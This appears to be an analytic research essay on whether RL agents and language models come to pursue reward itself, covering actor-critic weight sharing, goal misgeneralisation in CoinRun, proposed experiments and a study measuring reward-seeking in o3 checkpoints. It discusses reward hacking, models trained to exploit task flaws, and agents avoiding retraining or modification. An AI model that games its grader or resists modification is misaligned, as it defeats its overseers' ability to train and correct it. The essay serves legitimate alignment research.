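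Even this might not be enough, because "this program will pass the tests" is also an ordinary prediction about the world. A model could make it by reading the test code, without having learned anything about its own reward. Repeating the experiment on a copy of the model from before training would help. If the unit responded to quitting early only after training, the reward must have changed what the unit represents.

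The maze study doesn't rely on correct answers, since its model collects a return over several moves. But success and reward still go together, because doing well in the maze means collecting a high return. The study does show that the direction is not a pure measure of return. Both before and after training, the readout depended on how the model learned of an outcome, even when the outcome was the same. A critic's prediction should depend on the return still to come, not on how the model learned of the outcome.

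Reward could also become linked to meanings that the model already has. In *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models*, a summary of work with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, Andy argues for this on the grounds that everything in a language model is entangled. For example, rewarding something bad in training can make the model bad more generally. A direction that predicts maze rewards might then partly represent a broader sense that things are going well, which the model first learned from text.

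Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies using reward from a second model that predicted which summaries people would prefer. When they trained a policy too hard against this model, the predicted preference kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Researchers could train one probe on such a policy to predict the reward and another to predict people's actual judgements, then examine the summaries on which the probes disagree. If the features that strengthened during training tracked the reward on those summaries, they would be predicting more than whether people like a summary.

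## What a shared network implies about motivation

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer argues that an agent will never learn the goal "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. Training will still favour a model that chooses actions by working towards something closely correlated with reward, but the model's goal will be that other thing. On this account, the CoinRun result is unsurprising, because rewarding an agent for reaching a coin on the right selects for heading towards coins and also for heading right, and the agent may learn either.

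### The objection from weight sharing

In the discussion under the essay, one commenter pointed out that many methods add a critic, a value function that learns directly from the rewards. Ringer replied that this changes nothing for the policy network in methods such as PPO, because the advantages come in only afterwards, during training. Another commenter noted that actors and critics often share weights, so the critic's gradients, which come from reward, also change the weights that the actor uses. This commenter argued that the actor therefore gets all the information it needs about the reward, for most practical purposes.

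These claims are compatible because Ringer describes what enters the network while it acts, and the objection concerns what training leaves in the weights. A network that has never received a reward as input can still predict reward well. But whether the actor has "all the information it needs" depends on what it needs the information for. A good critic gives the shared torso enough information to predict the return from the present state, but that prediction doesn't rank the available actions.

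Ringer was less sure about agents that plan. He thought MuZero's search does "want" plans that score highly on its value function, which correlates with reward but isn't reward. The first commenter thought the whole system could fairly be said to want reward if the search also counted predicted rewards, which it does. The disagreement matters when the predictions are wrong, because the search then favours whatever the model wrongly predicts will be rewarded.

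Another commenter argued that if a reward function is simple enough for some models to optimise it already, training will eventually select reward maximisers. In reply, Ringer imagined a reward equal to the number of times the letter e appears in a model's output, and a model that tries to maximise that number. He would call that model a "letter 'e' maximiser", not a reward maximiser. The commenter saw no real difference, because the model's goal and the reward function would be identical. The difference would appear if the training code started to reward the letter a, because a letter-e maximiser would keep writing e's until further training changed it.

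### Turner's argument and the critic

*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, whether or not it represents reward explicitly. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, but limits the argument to methods like PPO that learn a policy without a model of the environment. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins when it acted, so training strengthens those computations. Training strengthens a concern for reward only if that concern helped to choose the action. It does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Turner still expects capable agents to care about reward as a secondary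 and weaker value.

The essay also discusses value-based methods such as value iteration. A high reward in one state raises the estimates for the states that lead to it, then for the states before those, until the whole table reflects it. An agent that followed these estimates would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The reward affects the whole table because value iteration updates every state, but a real agent doesn't try everything. A critic trained on the agent's own experience can predict reward only from sources the agent has met and things that resemble them, and this is all a shared torso can learn from it.

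In the comments on Turner's essay, Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as a number in its input. The agent might become curious about the number, notice that its own behaviour affects it, and consider trying to raise it. Any slight tendency to do so would bring more reward, so training would strengthen that tendency. Turner replied that this might produce a circuit that predicts reward, but that a prediction need not motivate anything. He said he can roughly predict his own brain's reward signals without being a reward optimiser.

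Another commenter, Vaniver, supposed that one of the network's weights controls how strongly it chooses actions for their reward, and argued that training would increase that weight. Turner answered that this assumes the hardest part, that the network already has such a weight. But he conceded that if the network already had a reward-seeking structure, he would expect training to give it substantial influence, though he was very uncertain.

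Another dispute was about agents that plan. Turner described an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and can now reach a blueberry that gives 100. He argued that the agent might avoid the blueberry if it foresaw that eating it would retrain it to seek blueberries. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that could foresee the retraining could also foresee the reward, and bet that EfficientZero, a planning agent descended from MuZero, would take the blueberry. Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment. The outcome would probably depend on whether the agent's value estimates already covered blueberries, since a planner uses those estimates to choose actions.

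### The best case that sharing matters

Turner's concession makes weight sharing important. A shared critic supplies only one part of a reward-seeking structure, an estimate of return in the same features that the policy uses.

The value head computes its prediction as a weighted sum of the torso's features, and the policy head can compute the same sum for any action. Training can therefore make an action depend on the predicted return just by adjusting the policy head's weights on existing features. A separate actor would first have to develop those features without a loss that directly trains them.

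The policy gradient shows when this adjustment will happen. Suppose there are two actions and h is the predicted return relative to its average. When the agent takes the first action, that action's weight on h moves in proportion to A₁(1 − π₁)h, where A₁ is its advantage and π₁ its probability. When the agent takes the second action, the same weight moves by −A₂π₁h. Averaging over how often the agent takes each action gives

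π₁ · π₂ · (Q₁ − Q₂) · h

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected returns after each action.

For example, an agent can jump across a gap or take a slow bridge. On easy levels the predicted return is high (h = +1) and jumping is better by 1. On hard levels the predicted return is low (h = −1) and the bridge is better by 1. If the agent initially chooses each option half the time, the change in the policy's weight on h for jumping is 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 on easy levels and 0.25 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.25 on hard ones, so training makes the agent steadily more willing to jump when its predicted return is high. If jumping were better by 1 on every level, the changes would be +0.25 and −0.25, which cancel, and the agent would learn to jump without using the prediction.

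Training therefore makes the policy use the estimate wherever the estimate helps show which action is better. This could be common, because one number summarises danger, distance and remaining opportunities. The estimate could also help in many situations, while a feature for a particular obstacle helps only near that obstacle. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly argues that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because that goal gets reinforced in more circumstances.

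Paul Christiano's objection to Turner strengthens the case. He argued that agents would learn to seek task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Where they differ even slightly, a policy that tracks expected reward will score higher. In a shared network, the value loss keeps an estimate of expected reward up to date, and that estimate reflects those differences.

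However, the formula also shows why the policy might never rely on the estimate. When the agent chooses each action half the time, π₁π₂ is 0.25. Once some other cue leads it to choose the correct action 99% of the time, π₁π₂ is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Turner's example is an agent that already grabs and licks any lollipop it sees, which leaves little for a reward-based motive to improve. The agent may learn a simple cue such as "move right" faster than a good estimate of return, and the estimate would then gain less influence over the policy.

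### From an estimate to a motive

The agent at the gap uses its predicted return, but it doesn't jump in order to raise it. For a shared estimate to become a motive, four conditions have to hold:

1. The torso encodes the estimate.
2. The policy head uses it differently for different actions.
3. The estimate covers the outcomes of possible actions, and not just the present state.
4. It follows reward itself when reward and its usual companions separate.

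Any shared network with an accurate critic meets the encoding condition, because the value head can predict return accurately only if the shared features carry information about it. Meeting the condition is only weak evidence of motivation, since networks without a critic often encode return too.

The policy head probably also uses the estimate to some extent, since it would be a coincidence if its weights were set so that the predicted return had no effect on the actions' relative probabilities. But the effect could be tiny, and the policy can use features that predict value without using the total predicted return. In CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw feature both lowered the predicted return and helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. The policy may respond to that feature without using the total. If it used the total, it should respond in a similar way to any change that lowers the prediction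 by the same amount, whether the cause is a buzzsaw, an enemy or a longer route to the coin, but those experiments didn't test this.

A shared state-value critic helps much less with comparing the outcomes of actions. For that, the network has to predict where each action leads and estimate the return from there. The value head can't supply these estimates to the torso, because it comes after the torso and information flows only forwards. The torso would need its own copy of the value estimator in an earlier layer and would have to apply it to each predicted outcome. Sharing makes it easy for the policy to use the value estimate for the current state, but this comparison is still hard to learn.

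As a shortcut, an agent with memory could carry on while its predicted return rises and change direction when it falls, much as bacteria find food by following a rising concentration of nutrients. It would only need to compare its present estimate with the previous one. But a good agent can't always raise its predicted return. Suppose a coin is worth 10 and ends the episode. The prediction climbs towards 10 as the agent approaches, then drops to 0 when it takes the coin, because no more reward is available. An agent that only followed the rising prediction would stop next to the coin and never take it.

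To avoid this, the agent would have to add the reward it just received to the new prediction, and an ordinary policy doesn't receive the reward. Training could still produce a policy that follows the prediction most of the way and then collects anything that looks like a coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent did not behave as if it were following its prediction, at least beyond the permeable wall.

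Critics that predict a return for every action are different because, if a shared torso supports those predictions, the policy head can rank the actions by learning output weights close to the critic's. Xiao and colleagues' CASA builds this connection into the agent, while MuZero's search uses a model to compare actions. At this stage, the type of critic may matter more than whether the actor shares its torso.

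The last condition is the hardest to meet. CoinRun's critic did not meet it, since an agent seeking high value predictions would have pursued the wall. The value loss measures accuracy in the states the agent visits, so if the coin and the wall always appear together there, it does not favor a critic that tracks one over a critic that tracks the other.

A critic has one advantage over a fixed habit, because its targets keep coming from actual rewards. If the reward moves during training, the critic's predictions eventually follow, and a policy that uses them could change quickly. To test whether a shared network's policy does use them, researchers could move the reward to a new object and train the network on recorded episodes in which that object earns reward, using only the value loss. If the agent then headed for the new object, its policy would probably be using the critic's predictions.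 It would have to head for that object in particular, because value gradients can also change behaviour by accident.

Even an agent that met all four conditions might pursue return, which a critic predicts, rather than the total reward of an episode. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that seek reward on the episode from agents that seek return on the current action. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 5 now or 6 two steps later, and the discount factor is 0.9. The returns are 5 and 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, so an agent that seeks return takes the 5, while one that seeks total reward waits for the 6. When a language model gets one undiscounted reward at the end of its answer, the two kinds of agent behave alike.

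Redwood Research also points out that an agent does not need to work out at every step how to maximise return, because it can store most of that reasoning as habits. The agent could then behave as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense without consulting any estimate while acting. The four conditions describe only the route to motivation that a shared critic might make easier.

### Does a separate critic keep reward out of the actor?

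When the actor and critic are separate networks and there is no value distillation, the value loss doesn't update the actor's weights, and an engineer can delete the critic after training without changing how the agent plays. The trained actor therefore doesn't use the critic to choose actions, but it could still compute its own estimate of return.

Garcin and colleagues measured a 37% increase in return information in separate actors, which shows that an actor can encode this information without a value loss. Most of the increase probably came from what was on the screen, though. Finding return information in a separate actor may be stronger evidence that the policy uses it than finding it in a shared torso. The policy loss can only strengthen a feature through its effect on action probabilities, so if it built a feature that predicts return, that feature must have affected the agent's actions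 at some point in training. In a shared torso, the value loss could have built the same feature for the value head alone.

A feature can affect actions for one reason and predict return for another, which limits this inference. For example, a feature for a visible goal helps the actor steer and also indicates that reward is near. The actor features in Garcin and colleagues' experiments tended to specialise in information relevant to actions, which fits this explanation.

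The separate actor has no built-in way to compare outcomes either. Its training uses advantages, which do distinguish between actions, but they only scale the changes to its weights. It also has no special access to reward as distinct from the things that usually accompany it. Still, if estimating future reward would help the actor earn more, the policy gradient can favour that computation, as it can in a shared torso. Without a ready-made estimate, a separate actor may learn to do this more slowly or not at all, but training still selects for reward.

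Some agents described as having separate networks, such as Phasic Policy Gradient, still train the actor to predict return through value distillation. They therefore belong with shared-network agents in the argument about motivation.

### Deleting the value head

Deleting the value head from a shared network leaves its features and the agent's actions unchanged, so if the agent was motivated by reward before the deletion, it still is.

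Removing the value head takes away a convenient way to study the network, though. Langosco and colleagues used the value head to discover that their critic favoured the wall, and would otherwise have had to train a new probe. Continuing actor-critic training would also require training a new value head. Unlike agents that act directly from the policy, MuZero uses a search that needs the value head to choose moves.

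To stop a shared estimate from influencing an ordinary policy, researchers would have to remove it from the features that the policy head reads. Suppose there are two features, with values 3 and 1, and the value head reads only the first. The score for moving right is the first feature, 3, and the score for jumping is twice the second, 2. Deleting the value head leaves both scores unchanged, but setting the first feature to zero lowers the score for moving right to 0, so jumping becomes the more likely action.

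In a real network, this would also remove anything else the feature represents, as with the buzzsaw. The torso might also hold other copies of the estimate in a form that a linear head doesn't use. A change in behaviour would therefore show only that the policy uses something in that direction, and the policy might still use predicted return even if its behaviour didn't change.

### A coin and a counter

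A hypothetical game helps separate the different views. Every training level has five coins, each worth a reward of 1, and a counter in the corner of the screen shows the total collected. Two agents learn the game with PPO, one with a shared network and one with separate networks and no value distillation. Both see the last few frames, so they can tell when the counter has just gone up.

Researchers then freeze the weights and place each agent on a blue tile it has never seen. For every step it stays there, the counter rises by 1 and the game records a real reward of 1. A coin is visible to the right, but it no longer brings reward or moves the counter. With 20 steps left, an agent that stays earns 20, and one that leaves for the coin earns almost nothing. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser would stay.

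| View | Shared agent | Separate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only shapes the weights (Ringer and Turner) | Goes for the coin, or follows another habit from training | The same |
| Sharing turns predicted reward into a motive | Stays, if its estimate recognises the new source of reward | Goes for the coin |
| Training data and task decide | Goes for the coin if training never separated it from the counter, and may stay if it often did | The same |

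The condition in the second row is harder to meet than it looks. Ignoring discounting, a perfect player's remaining return in training is five minus the number on the counter. A critic that learned this rule would predict 5 when the agent arrives on the tile and 2 after three steps, although the true remaining return is then 17. If the shared agent tried to keep its predicted return high, it would have a reason to leave. If it also treated each rise in the counter as a reward, it would gain 1 in reward and lose 1 in predicted return at every step, so the estimate would give it no reason to stay or leave. Once the counter passed five, the critic would be extrapolating and could predict almost anything.

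The shared agent might stay on the tile if its critic had instead learned to count the coins in view and its policy also treated a rising counter as reward. Each step on the tile would then add 1 without lowering the prediction. The claim that sharing leads to reward-seeking therefore depends on which of several equally accurate rules the critic has learned.

If training resumes, the difference between the agents could disappear. Suppose the critic predicts 2 and the agent happens to stay for the remaining 17 steps. The full return is 17, so the first of those steps has an advantage of about +15. This makes staying much more likely in both agents, because the advantage affects the actor's training whether or not the actor shares a torso with the critic. The shared torso also gets a large value gradient, which could speed up the change or disrupt it. But even if both agents learned to stay,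 they might be following the blue tile rather than the counter.

Researchers could also disconnect the counter, so that the number rises but the game records no reward. A frozen agent that stayed would then be following the counter. It couldn't do any better, because the screen looks the same whether or not the counter is connected, and an agent with no other source of information can pursue only visible signs of reward. To separate reward from all of its signs, researchers would need an agent that can learn that the counter is broken from another source.

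### How much can architecture matter?

Language models can learn about their rewards by reading about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used this to test whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores the model's answers. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a particular style of Python code, and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences.

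The measure, called the grader gap, is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the copy that believes the grader rewards the style uses it in 80% of programs, and the other copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out simpler explanations, such as the model using the style because it has just read so much about it.

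Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check on the method, they compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the trained version. A similarly trained version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

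This supports the position that architecture matters little compared with training data and task. The o3 checkpoints come from one run, so the gap grew because of further training, not a different network design. The models also changed their behaviour after reading documents, without being rewarded for the new style. A return estimate learned from earlier rewards would not have contained the invented preference, although a value head might respond to it if it already used a feature such as "the grader will like this". The policy could use that feature directly, with or without a value head.

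In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, with no change to the network's architecture. In language models, many of the value neurons that predict a correct answer existed before reinforcement learning. A critic is therefore not the only source of information about likely reward, and in a pretrained model it may not be the main one.

But none of this compares a shared network with separate ones, so a critic could still affect how quickly reward-seeking develops during a run like o3's. The Højmark measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

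Architecture should matter most when the training data leave the goal open. If the coin is always beside the wall, heading for coins and moving right earn the same reward, and the agent's choice between them depends on which features are easiest to learn. In a shared network, the value loss changes those features. On Procgen, it can determine whether an agent hardly learns or does well, so it could plausibly affect which goal an agent picks up. As more training levels separate the coin from the wall, an agent that follows the wrong cue loses reward, and the policy gradient corrects it whether the networks are shared or separate.

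An experiment could test whether sharing a network affects what agents pursue by training agents with shared and separate actor and critic networks on CoinRun, on the same schedule, with the coin placed at random in 0%, 2% or 10% of levels. If the two designs pursued the coin equally often at every percentage, sharing would have little effect on what these agents pursue. If they differed at 0% but behaved alike at 10%, the architecture would matter only where the data left the goal ambiguous.
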